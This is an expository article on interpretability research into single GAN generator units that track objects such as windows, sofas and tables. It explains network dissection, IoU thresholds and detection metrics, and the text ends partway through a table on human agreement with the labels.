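# Single-unit detectors of object presence in GAN-generated images

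## How a GAN makes an image and what a unit is

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes images using two neural networks trained in competition. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photographs. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), and within a few years GANs were producing images of faces, bedrooms and kitchens that often pass for photographs. The generator builds each picture in stages, through layers of internal channels called units. Some units are active mainly when the finished picture shows one kind of object. For instance, unit 314 of a generator that makes kitchens tends to be active when the kitchen has a large window, although the network was trained without labels for windows. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what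 goes on inside trained networks, investigate how well such a unit indicates that the object is present and whether it helps to produce the object.

Units of this kind first drew wide attention in scene classifiers, networks that take in a photograph and name the type of place it shows. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2015, found many single units that picked out objects. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) had earlier obtained high-level features from unlabeled images. GANs have since lost the lead in image generation. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) dates the dominance of diffusion models, which start from noise and clean it up step by step, from 2020. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation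 in the New Era*, list diffusion, flow matching, autoregressive models and hybrids as the methods behind current systems, but not GANs. GANs are still fast because they need only one pass through the network, while a diffusion model often needs tens to hundreds, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). Researchers continue to work on GANs for that reason. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) trains GANs on the newer transformer architecture, and *ROAD* (2026) uses a GAN's training signal alone to turn the diffusion model SDXL into a one-step generator. Researchers have studied object units most closely in an older generator, from 2017.

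### The two networks

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016) describes training as a game. The discriminator receives pictures, half of them real and half from the generator, and for each picture $x$ it outputs $D(x)$, the probability that $x$ is real. Goodfellow compares the discriminator to the police and the generator to a counterfeiter, who must learn to make money that is indistinguishable from real money.

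Each training step draws a batch of photographs and a batch of random vectors $z$, and the generator $G$ turns the vectors into pictures $G(z)$. An optimizer then changes the weights of both networks slightly. It changes the discriminator's weights so as to lower the cost

$$J_D = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(x)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. This cost is small when $D$ is near 1 for photographs and near 0 for generated pictures. In the version that Goodfellow recommends over the simplest one, the generator's cost is

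$$J_G = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))],$$

which is small when the discriminator takes generated pictures for real. If both networks had enough capacity, the game would have its equilibrium where generated pictures follow the same distribution as the photographs and $D$ equals ½ everywhere.

Neither formula contains a term for windows or any other object. The generator does not receive the photographs, and its weights change only through gradients that pass through the discriminator (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*). A kitchen generator therefore encodes information about windows only because kitchens with convincing windows in sensible places are harder to tell from real kitchens. People discard the discriminator after training, and all the units discussed from here on belong to the generator.

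### From 512 random numbers to a kitchen

The main studies of object units use a design called Progressive GAN. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, began training with 4×4-pixel pictures and then added layers to both networks, doubling the resolution each time. The networks learned large-scale structure first and detail later. They also replaced the loss functions above with a variant that trains more stably, in which the discriminator gives each picture a score instead of a probability. Their training photographs included LSUN, a large collection sorted into 30 categories, including kitchens, and they trained a separate network for each category.

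In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined the trained kitchen generator layer by layer. The generator has 15 convolutional layers.

| Layers | Grid | Units in each layer | Patch of the final picture under one grid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 | 64×64 pixels |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 | 32×32 pixels |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 | 16×16 pixels |
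| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 | 8×8 pixels |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 | 4×4 pixels |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 | 2×2 pixels |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 | 1 pixel |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 1 pixel |

An image of a kitchen begins as a vector of 512 random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The first layer has 512 units, each of which computes one number for every cell in a 4×4 grid. Each of these numbers is a weighted sum of the 512 random numbers, with its own set of weights.

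In layers 2 through 14, each unit computes its value at a cell from a 3×3 block of cells in the previous layer. It multiplies the values of all that layer's units in the block by its own weights and adds the results. If the previous layer has 512 units, each unit has 9 × 512 = 4,608 weights. The unit uses the same weights at every cell, which makes the layer convolutional. A simple nonlinear step then leaves positive sums unchanged and shrinks negative sums to a fifth of their size.

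Karras and colleagues added one more operation, to stop the signals in the two competing networks from growing without limit. At each cell they divide every unit's number by the root mean square of all the units' numbers at that cell:

$$b^u = \frac{a^u}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(a^j)^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $a^u$ is the number from unit $u$, $N$ is how many units the layer has and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. One consequence is easy to overlook when reading about single units. The next layer receives each unit's value only in proportion to the others at the same cell, so a value of 8 carries more weight where the other units have small values than where they have large ones.

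Between groups of layers, the network doubles the grid's width and height by copying each number into a 2×2 block. By layer 4 ("layer4" in the papers), the kitchen consists of 512 grids of 8×8 numbers, or 32,768 numbers in total. By layer5, it is 512 grids of 16×16, or 131,072 numbers. Later layers have finer grids and fewer units, and the last one combines the 32 numbers at each pixel into a red, a green and a blue value, producing a picture of 256×256 pixels. Some papers list 14 internal layers for such a network instead of 15 because they leave out this last step.

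### Unit, feature map, activation

A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one set of weights and the grid of numbers they produce. A unit's number only gives its place in the layer's list of channels, so unit 314 of layer5 has no special relation to unit 313.

A unit produces a grid of numbers for each picture. This grid is the unit's feature map, and each number in it is the unit's activation at that position. A unit in layer5 has 256 activations per picture. Each corresponds to a patch of 16×16 pixels in the final image, so the feature map is a very coarse map of the scene. The correspondence is loose because every later convolution lets neighboring cells affect one another.

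To ask whether a unit goes with windows in a whole picture, one needs a single number per picture. Bau and colleagues use the peak activation, the largest value anywhere in the feature map. If $a_u(p)$ is the activation of unit $u$ at position $p$, the score is

$$\text{peak}_u = \max_p a_u(p).$$

Because the score is a unit's peak activation, a unit with one strong cell in a corner scores the same as a unit that is equally strong over half the image. This is reasonable for detecting presence, since a window counts as present wherever it appears, but a high peak doesn't show how large the object is or how many there are. Peaks are also on different scales in different units, so each unit needs its own threshold.

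### Why "detector" is an odd word here

The word "detector" makes sense for a unit in a scene classifier, which takes in a photograph, responds to it through its units, and then outputs the name of the scene. Zhou and colleagues studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, without any labels for the objects in them. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, the 60 image regions that activated a unit most strongly and asked what the regions had in common. In the last convolutional stage, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects. Among the rest, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each of the six to a different type of lamp. A photograph of a bedroom either contains a lamp or doesn't before a lamp unit responds to it, so the unit's response can be right or wrong.

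In a generator, layer5 computes its activations before the image exists. Bau and colleagues illustrate this with unit 381 of the kitchen generator, whose active regions coincide with lamp shades. They point out that the unit cannot be detecting lamp shades, because it activates before there is an image, and that it is instead part of the computation that draws them. They still use the word "detector", which is convenient as long as the reader remembers that the activation comes first. Halfway through the computation, the unit's activation provides a forecast of whether the finished image will contain a lamp shade, and that forecast may be wrong.

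Every unit in a layer is computed before the image, so this order cannot distinguish the units that produce an object from those that merely accompany it. Suppose a unit shaped only curtains, and earlier layers strongly tended to place curtains and windows together. That unit would predict windows well while contributing nothing to them. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, therefore test association and causation separately. They first measure how well a unit's active region overlaps with an object, using a score called intersection over union (IoU), and then force units on and off to see whether the object appears and disappears.

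### What exactly is in question

It may seem surprising that a layer halfway through a generator should "know" about windows at all. In one sense it has to. Cut the generator at any layer and write $\mathbf{r}$ for everything that layer produces, all its feature maps together. The first part of the network computes $\mathbf{r} = h(\mathbf{z})$ from the random vector, and the remaining layers compute the picture from $\mathbf{r}$ alone:

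$$\mathbf{x} = f(\mathbf{r}) = f(h(\mathbf{z})).$$

If the picture shows a window, then $\mathbf{r}$ contains the information that it will, because the remaining layers compute the picture from $\mathbf{r}$. Bau and colleagues therefore ask how the layer encodes this information rather than whether it is present.

The argument requires that no new random numbers enter after the cut. Goodfellow notes that designers may feed random numbers into a generator at any depth, and in such a network a middle layer might not determine every object in the image. Progressive GAN receives random numbers only at the start, so it meets the condition.

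On its own, the argument shows very little, because it applies equally well to the 512 random numbers the GAN starts from, which also determine every window in the picture, and to the 196,608 color values it outputs. Nobody expects one random number or one color value to represent a window. Information can be present in a set of numbers even if extracting it takes most of a neural network.

The open question is whether the layer represents the object explicitly, which Bau and colleagues define in terms of units. The numbers in $\mathbf{r}$ at the positions $P$ where the object might appear can be split into those from some set of units $U$ and those from all the other units. The layer represents the object explicitly if $U$ can be chosen so that the object's appearance at $P$ depends mainly on the units in $U$ and hardly at all on the rest. Out of 512 units, $U$ might contain one or twenty,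 or there might be no small set that works.

A single-unit detector is the most demanding case because comparing one channel's peak activation with a threshold would have to be enough to tell whether the object is present. The training losses don't require this. A generator that spread its representation of windows across all 512 units would do just as well in training if its images looked the same.

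### Counting hits and false alarms

A unit's prediction about an object is yes or no for each image, so the measures used for any yes-or-no test apply. The unit counts as active when its peak activation passes a chosen threshold. In an invented example, someone generates 100 images of kitchens, and a separately trained vision model, the reference segmenter, finds a large window in 40 of them.

| | Window in the picture | No window | Total |
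|---|---|---|---|
| Unit above threshold | 30 hits | 12 false alarms | 42 |
| Unit below threshold | 10 misses | 48 correct rejections | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Five measures follow from the table:

- The hit rate, also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of window pictures on which the unit is active: 30/40 = 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of windowless pictures on which it is active: 12/60 = 20%.
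- Precision is the share of active cases that really have a window: 30/42, or about 71%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate: (75% + 80%)/2 = 77.5%. Chance is 50%.
- Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate: 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. Chance is 0 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Balanced accuracy and informedness carry the same information on different scales, since informedness is always twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Informedness shows more directly how much better than guessing a unit is, because it is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. A unit with a balanced accuracy of 77.5% has an informedness of 0.55, which is little more than halfway from guessing to perfect detection.

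Plain accuracy, the share of all pictures on which the unit is right, is 78% in this example, but it is a poor measure when the object is rare. If only 100 of 1,000 pictures have windows, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, the unit gets 75 hits and 180 false alarms. Its accuracy rises to 79.5%, yet a unit that was never active would score 90%. Precision drops from 71% to 29%, although the unit behaves as before. Balanced accuracy and informedness do not change, so they are the right measures for comparing a common object with a rare one. Plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when the two columns contain the same number of pictures.

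A unit's score also depends on the threshold. In the first example, a lower threshold might raise the hits from 30 to 36 but also raise the false alarms from 12 to 30. The hit rate would rise to 90%, while informedness would fall from 0.55 to 0.40. Any unit can reach a hit rate of 100% with a low enough threshold, so a hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A threshold chosen to give the best score on one set of pictures will also score somewhat better on those pictures than on new ones.

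All of these figures use the segmenter's labels as the ground truth for which pictures have windows. If the segmenter fails to detect a window that the unit's activation correctly predicted, the table counts a false alarm. If it labels a framed painting as a window and the unit is inactive, the table wrongly counts a miss.

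## How a unit is matched to an object

Counting a unit's hits and false alarms requires first pairing the unit with an object. Layer5 of the kitchen generator has 512 units, and the list of classes used to study it has 1,825 entries, so there are more than 900,000 possible pairs. Dissection scores them all automatically. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure for image classifiers, using photographs in which people had already outlined the objects. Newly generated GAN images have no such outlines, so a segmentation model produces them.

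### From a feature map to a score

For a generator, the procedure has six steps:

1. Generate a sample of pictures and save every unit's feature map for each of them. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues scored their example units on 1,000 pictures.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the picture. A layer5 map grows from 16×16 numbers to 256×256 by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between grid points with weighted averages of the nearest ones.
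3. Choose a threshold and mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds it. These pixels are the unit's active region.
4. Run the reference segmenter on the picture to mark the pixels that belong to each class.
5. Compare the two sets of pixels over the whole sample and compute their IoU.
6. Repeat for every class, and label the unit with the class that has the highest IoU.

The classes include objects, parts, materials and colors. Bau and colleagues also split each object into the top, bottom, left and right halves of its bounding box, so a unit can get a label such as "top of window".

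Write $a_u(x,p)$ for the enlarged activation of unit $u$ at pixel $p$ of picture $x$, and $t$ for the threshold. Let $s_c(x,p)$ be 1 where the segmenter finds class $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The score is

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\left[a_u(x,p) > t \ \text{ and } \ s_c(x,p) = 1\right]}{\mathbb{P}_{x,p}\left[a_u(x,p) > t \ \text{ or } \ s_c(x,p) = 1\right]},$$

where $\mathbb{P}_{x,p}$ is the share of all pixels in all pictures. There is only one division, at the end, rather than a score for each picture and then an average. Pictures without windows therefore still affect a unit's score for windows, because any active pixels in them add to the denominator. Pictures with large windows also count for more than pictures with small ones.

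Suppose a unit is active on 1% of all pixels, windows cover 5%, and the two overlap on 0.8%. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{0.8}{1 + 5 - 0.8} = \frac{0.8}{5.2} \approx 15\%.$$

About 80% of the unit's active region lies on windows, but the score is low because the region covers only 16% of the window area. A unit active only at the center of each window would locate windows very well and still get a low IoU.

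Some units get no good label for reasons that have little to do with the unit. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) list several in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. The concept may be missing from the list of classes, as "the corner of a room" was from theirs, or it may be narrower than any listed class, such as the leg of a wooden stool. Enlarged maps can also be misaligned with the image by a few pixels. Because dissection scores units one at a time, it can't find a group of units that jointly represents an object.

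### Two rules for the threshold

The formula leaves $t$ open, and the two main studies of GAN units set it differently. In 2020, Bau and colleagues chose the level that a unit exceeds on 1% of all pixels in the sample, and used that level for every class. (The 2017 version for classifiers used the top 0.5%.) In 2018, Bau and colleagues had fitted a separate threshold to each pair of unit and class:

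$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(A_t; S_c)}{H(A_t, S_c)}.$$

Here $A_t$ indicates whether a pixel is above the threshold and $S_c$ whether it belongs to the class. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and the joint entropy $H$ measures the total uncertainty in the pair. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Bau and colleagues fitted the threshold on separate validation images to keep the fitting from inflating the score.

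A unit's score can depend more on the threshold rule than on the unit itself. At the top 1%, the unit in the example has a ratio of about 0.08. Suppose that lowering the threshold until the unit is active on 5% of pixels raises its overlap with windows to 3% of pixels. The ratio rises to about 0.21, so the fitted rule selects the lower threshold. The IoU is then 3/(5 + 5 − 3), or 43%, compared with 15% under the top-1% rule.

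The top-1% rule also puts a ceiling on the score. If a unit is active on a share $q$ of the pixels and the class covers a share $p$, the overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger. So

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p,q)}{\max(p,q)}.$$

With $q$ fixed at 1%, a unit can score at most 20% for windows that cover 5% of the pixels, even if its active region lies entirely within them. For a class that covers a quarter of all pixels, the maximum is 4%. Fitting the threshold removes this limit because the active region can grow to the size of the object.

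IoU scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable. In one of the 2018 examples, a unit in a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 34%. Under the top-1% rule, a unit could reach that score only if tables covered less than 3% of the pixels in the sample. The number of units each study counted as matching a class is not comparable either, since those counts depend on the scores.

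The threshold affects the label as well as the score. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou and colleagues varied the active share from 0.25% to 4% in a scene classifier. Looser thresholds caused more units to be labeled as a color, a texture or a large region. One unit was selective for paintings and another for horses, but at loose thresholds the best match for both was the color brown.

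The ceiling probably accounts for some of this, since brown covers far more pixels than horses do and cannot score well against a tiny active region. But it can't account for all of it. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco also found that lower thresholds favor colors and higher ones favor objects. The mix of labels still differed when they compared high and low ranges of activation that contained equal shares of the pixels. They attribute this to units responding to different concepts at different levels of activation. If they are right, a unit's label under the top-1% rule describes only its strongest activations.

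### What it takes to pass the cut-off

Every unit has a best-matching class, even if its activations are unrelated to any object, so researchers need a minimum score. In 2020, Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a class if its IoU was above 4%, the same cut-off as in the 2017 work on classifiers. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of research on concepts in networks, calls this cut-off low and surprising, and objects that the 2017 paper does not explain it.

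The cut-off is much easier to meet for small objects than for large ones. The table shows what share of a unit's active region must lie on the object to give an IoU of 4% under the top-1% rule.

| Share of all pixels the class covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the active region that must lie on the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 8% |
| 5% | 20% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 42% |
| 20% | 5% | 81% |
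| 25% | 4% | 100% |

If windows cover 5% of the sample's pixels, an active region scattered at random would have 5% of its pixels on windows. A window unit that barely passes has between four and five times that share on windows, but more than three quarters of its active region still lies on something else. No unit can match a class that covers more than a quarter of the pixels. For example, if walls fill 30% of a set of kitchen pictures, a unit active only on walls scores 3.3% and fails.

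In 2017, Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed how many units counted as detectors in each network but left the ranking of the networks stable. This supports using the cut-off to compare networks, which was their purpose, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular unit should be called a window detector.

The 2018 study of generators required an IoU above 5% and a pixel accuracy above 75%. Pixel accuracy usually means the share of pixels on which the unit and the segmenter agree. The second condition is easy to meet for a small object. If windows cover 5% of the pixels, a unit that is never active has a pixel accuracy of 95%. For larger objects, the condition can exclude units that pass the IoU threshold. A unit active on every pixel has an IoU equal to the share of pixels the class covers, so it passes the threshold for any class that covers more than 5%. Its pixel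 accuracy equals the same share, so the second condition excludes it unless the class covers more than 75%.

### Is IoU a good measure?

IoU itself may be the wrong score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit, most of them from earlier studies. They start with an invented unit that is active on pets. When shown six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active on the first three.

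| Label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label on which the unit is active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The correct label is "pet", which has the highest IoU. The first measure scores "animal" just as high, although it is too broad, and the second scores "dog" and "cat" just as high, although they are too narrow.

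Most people who use a unit to predict an object call the measure in the first column precision and the one in the second recall, or hit rate. Oikarinen and colleagues swap these names because they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction. So when they warn against relying on "recall", they mean what is called precision here, and their "inverse balanced accuracy" is the ordinary balanced accuracy.

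Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two tests, both of which start with a label that fits a unit. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the label's positive cases to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive cases until their number doubles, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. They ran the tests on real units in vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in over 90% of cases in every test. The next table gives the results for the real units.

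| Measure, in the usual terms | Name in the paper | Score fell with labels missing | Score fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Hit rate | Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fails |
| IoU | IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
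| F1 score | F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Cosine similarity also passed, as did one version of the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds. The F1 score equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. The measures that failed include the area under the ROC curve, a common summary of hits against false alarms, and the difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept.

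Most failures come from rare concepts. If a unit is active on exactly the 0.1% of pictures that contain some object, deleting half of that object's labels leaves the hit rate at 100%. The deleted cases now count as false alarms, but they are such a small share of the remaining pictures that balanced accuracy only falls from 100% to 99.975%. It changes so little because the measure does not depend on how common an object is. If half the pictures contain the object, the same deletion lowers balanced accuracy to 83%, and the problem disappears. Balanced accuracy is therefore a bad guide for choosing among hundreds of mostly rare labels, but this failure does not discredit it as a score for predicting windows in a sample where half the pictures have them.

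Although IoU passes, Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure. When they compared measures on units whose correct labels they knew, such as a classifier's output units, correlation separated correct from incorrect labels best, with an average score of 0.88 against 0.81 for IoU. They suggest that turning activations into a yes or no discards useful information. They also usually tuned the active share on a few validation units instead of fixing it at 1%. With a fixed 1%, IoU can become insensitive to missing labels too. If a unit's active region lies wholly inside a class that covers a quarter of all pixels, its IoU is 4.0%, and deleting half the labels at random only lowers it to 3.8%.

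### How far the label depends on the sample

Even a good measure gives an uncertain answer on a finite sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how uncertain. Let $m$ be the number of independent examples on which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured IoU is within

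$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of the value that an unlimited sample would give. For 1,000 such examples and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points, about as large as the 4% cut-off itself. A guarantee that covers all 1,825 classes at once, as choosing the best of them requires, needs $\delta/1825$ in place of $\delta$. With 1,000 examples for every class, the margin grows to 7.5 points.

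These are worst-case bounds, and the typical error is smaller. For an IoU near 5%, the ordinary formula for the error of a proportion gives about 1.4 points either way. But $m$ is easy to overestimate. A sample of 1,000 pictures has 65 million pixels, but the pixels of one window are far from independent. If only 30 of the pictures contain an object, the unit's score for that object depends heavily on those 30.

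Yan and colleagues also measured how often a unit keeps its label when the sample changes. They drew new samples from the same photographs with replacement, a method called the bootstrap, and repeated the dissection on each. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a unit's most frequent label came up in 79.2% of the resamples on average. In ConvNeXt-Base, a newer design, it came up in only 27.8%, and it took about seven labels per unit to account for 90% of the runs. Such an unstable label gives little information about the unit, but the procedure's output does not distinguish it from a stable one. Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of likely labels for each unit, which would also be an easy way to improve the studies of generators.

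A unit's label can also depend on the source of the photographs, which resampling leaves unchanged. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, dissected a scene classifier twice, with photographs and labels from two different collections. Of 123 units, 60 got very different labels. Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table unit with one collection and a horse unit with the other. With a generator, the pictures come from the model itself, so there is no outside collection of photographs to choose, and researchers can reduce sampling error by generating more. The labels still depend on the segmenter, which makes mistakes and has a fixed list of classes.

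### Overlap, presence and cause

If a unit has a high and stable IoU for windows, its active region tends to lie where the windows are. The further claims that the unit detects windows and that it makes them each need their own evidence.

A unit can predict an object's presence well even if the region where it activates overlaps little with the object. Unit 150 of a scene classifier that Bau and colleagues dissected has an IoU of 9.0% for airplanes, but a threshold on its peak activation separates photographs of airplanes from other photographs with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. One strong activation anywhere on the airplane is enough to pass the threshold, even if the active region doesn't match the airplane's outline.

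A unit can also have a high IoU but be a poor test of whether an object is present. In a set of 100 kitchen images, for example, a window might fill 30% of the picture in ten images and 1% in the other ninety. A unit that covers the ten large windows exactly and is inactive for all the small ones would have an IoU of 77%, because the large windows contain 77% of all the window pixels. But it would miss the window in 90 of the 100 kitchens. This is one reason to specify "large windows" when stating how well a unit predicts.

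Neither overlap nor prediction establishes that the unit helps to produce the object. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this objection to dissection in classifiers, where a unit may match a concept that plays no part in the network's decision. Bau and colleagues point out that in a generator, an object may also depend on several units together. They test for cause by forcing units on and off and measuring the average difference in how much of the object appears, which is called the average causal effect.

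## Which objects have matching units in scene generators

Ovens, chairs, windows, refrigerators and kitchen islands have matching units in the kitchen generator. In 2020, Bau and colleagues dissected every layer of the network and found the widest variety of matches in layer5. Using an IoU cut-off of 4%, they reported 19 units for objects, 41 for parts of objects, one for a material and six for colors.

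The 2020 figures of 19 for objects, 41 for parts, one for materials and six for colors are labeled as units, but they are probably counts of classes. Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), charts how many units match each class in a kitchen generator. The chart has 14 object classes, 33 part classes, one material (plastic) and six colors, and its scale runs up to 18 units for a single class. If one of these 54 classes has 18 units, there must be at least 71 matching units, but the 2020 figures add up to only 67. The thesis doesn't explain why its figures for objects and parts are lower. If the 2020 figures do count classes, more than 67 of layer5's 512 units match something, because classes such as ovens and chairs each have many units.

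Parts outnumber whole objects in both versions of the count, partly because of how Bau and colleagues define parts. Of the 33 part classes in the thesis, 32 are halves of an object's bounding box, so one kind of object can appear in the list four times. Thirteen are left or right halves, whereas a scene classifier that Bau charted in the same way has only tops, bottoms and a few named parts such as heads. One plausible reason is that a classifier can recognize a kitchen without telling the left side of a window from the right, while a generator has to draw each side in its place. Unit 314 may be a part unit, since it appears in the 2020 paper once as specific to windows and once as specific to window parts.

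In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues reported higher scores for units in other generators, though they used thresholds fitted to each class, which tend to raise the score. Unit 65 in layer3 of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and unit 37 in layer4 of a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. These are loose fits. If the table unit's active region has the same total area as the tables, only about half of each overlaps the other. But the tables it matches differ in color, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit does not simply match one pattern of pixels. In the table unit's layer, 31 of the 512 units (6%) match tables or parts of tables, and in the sofa unit's layer, 65 of 512 (13%) match sofas.

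### Objects appear in the middle layers

Bau and colleagues also dissected all 14 internal layers of the living-room generator. In the first layer, hardly any units matched an object, though two tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units for objects and parts, with the greatest variety in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 on, most of the matching units corresponded to materials, edges and colors.

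In a classifier, units match the widest variety of objects at the end of the network. The 2020 study included VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. The table compares two of its layers, each with 512 units, with layer5 of the kitchen generator. This comparison assumes that the generator's figures are counts of classes.

| Network and layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colors |
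|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen generator, layer5 | 19 | 41 | 1 | 6 |
| Scene classifier, two layers before the last convolutional layer | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Scene classifier, last convolutional layer | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The classifier has a higher object count because its photographs show beaches, airfields and streets as well as kitchens, and so contain many more kinds of object, not because it represents objects better. The difference in which layers contain the object units is more informative. In a classifier, the units for objects that help to identify the scene are in the layers just before the output, which names the scene. A generator has to output pixels, so its last layers handle surfaces and edges, and its object units are in earlier layers.

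Some of the pattern across the generator's layers may come from the measurement. A first-layer unit has a 4×4 grid, so its active region can only be a few large blobs. It could not match the outline of a lamp even if its activation predicted lamps perfectly. The ceiling is one of the few things such a coarse map can fit, because it is large and nearly always at the top of the picture. The late layers have fewer units that could produce a match: 128 in layer 10 and 32 in layer 14. Their small number can't explain why the late units match materials and colors instead of objects, which probably reflects a real change in what the layers compute.

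### Scene type, training and design

Which objects have matching units depends on the training photographs. Bau and colleagues compared layer4 in generators for four types of scene. The kitchen generator had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools. The conference-room generator had units for seats, and separate units for a person's head and body. A church generator has units for trees, doors and domes, according to Bau's thesis.

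Bau and colleagues dissected layer4 of a bedroom generator at several points during training and found that, as training went on, more units matched objects, the matches covered more kinds of object, and the average IoU rose. They take this as a sign that the network gradually learns the structure of a bedroom. However, part of the rise may come from better segmentation, because Progressive GAN begins training with very small images, which give the segmenter less detail.

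Which objects have matching units also depends on the design of the GAN, including changes outside the generator. Bau and colleagues compared three versions of Progressive GAN trained by Karras and colleagues. The second version adds a statistic to the baseline that tells the discriminator how much the images in a batch vary, which helps it detect a generator whose images are too alike. With this change, the number of object, part and material types that had matching units rose by more than 40%. The third version adds pixelwise normalization, the division by the root mean square described earlier, and the number of units that match a class rose by 19%. Because the first figure counts types and the second counts units, comparing them doesn't show which change had the larger effect.

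The effect of the batch statistic is the more surprising of the two, since only the discriminator receives it. The generator's layers stayed the same, but its units matched more kinds of object because the training signal had changed. The pictures also became more realistic with each change, so better generators had more interpretable units in this comparison, but three networks are too few to establish a rule.

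Chance differences between training runs could also account for part of both figures, since the comparison has only one network of each version. In classifiers, such differences seem to be small. In an experiment in Bau's thesis, three repeats of training AlexNet, an older image classifier, with new random starting weights produced similar numbers of matching units. Normalization does not always help, though. In the same experiment, batch normalization, which rescales each unit separately using statistics from a batch of pictures, significantly reduced the number of matching units. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets training mix several concepts into each unit more easily. Pixelwise normalization preserves the proportions between the units at a position, which may be why it did not have this effect.

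### Do people agree with the labels?

All of these counts depend on automatic labels. Bau and colleagues used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the labels for one layer, layer4 of a living-room generator. Workers saw the images on which each of the 512 units was most active, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions, 3,728 in total. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as interpretable to people if at least half of its descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". They then compared these words with the labels from dissection and asked another group of workers to rate the accuracy of both.

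| Units in layer4 of the living-room generator | Number |
|---|---|
| All units | 512 |
| Workers agreed on a word | 201 |
| Workers agreed, and dissection gave a label with an IoU above 5% | 154 |
| Most raters judged that dissection label accurate | 149 |
| The dissection label was the same word that the workers used | 104 |

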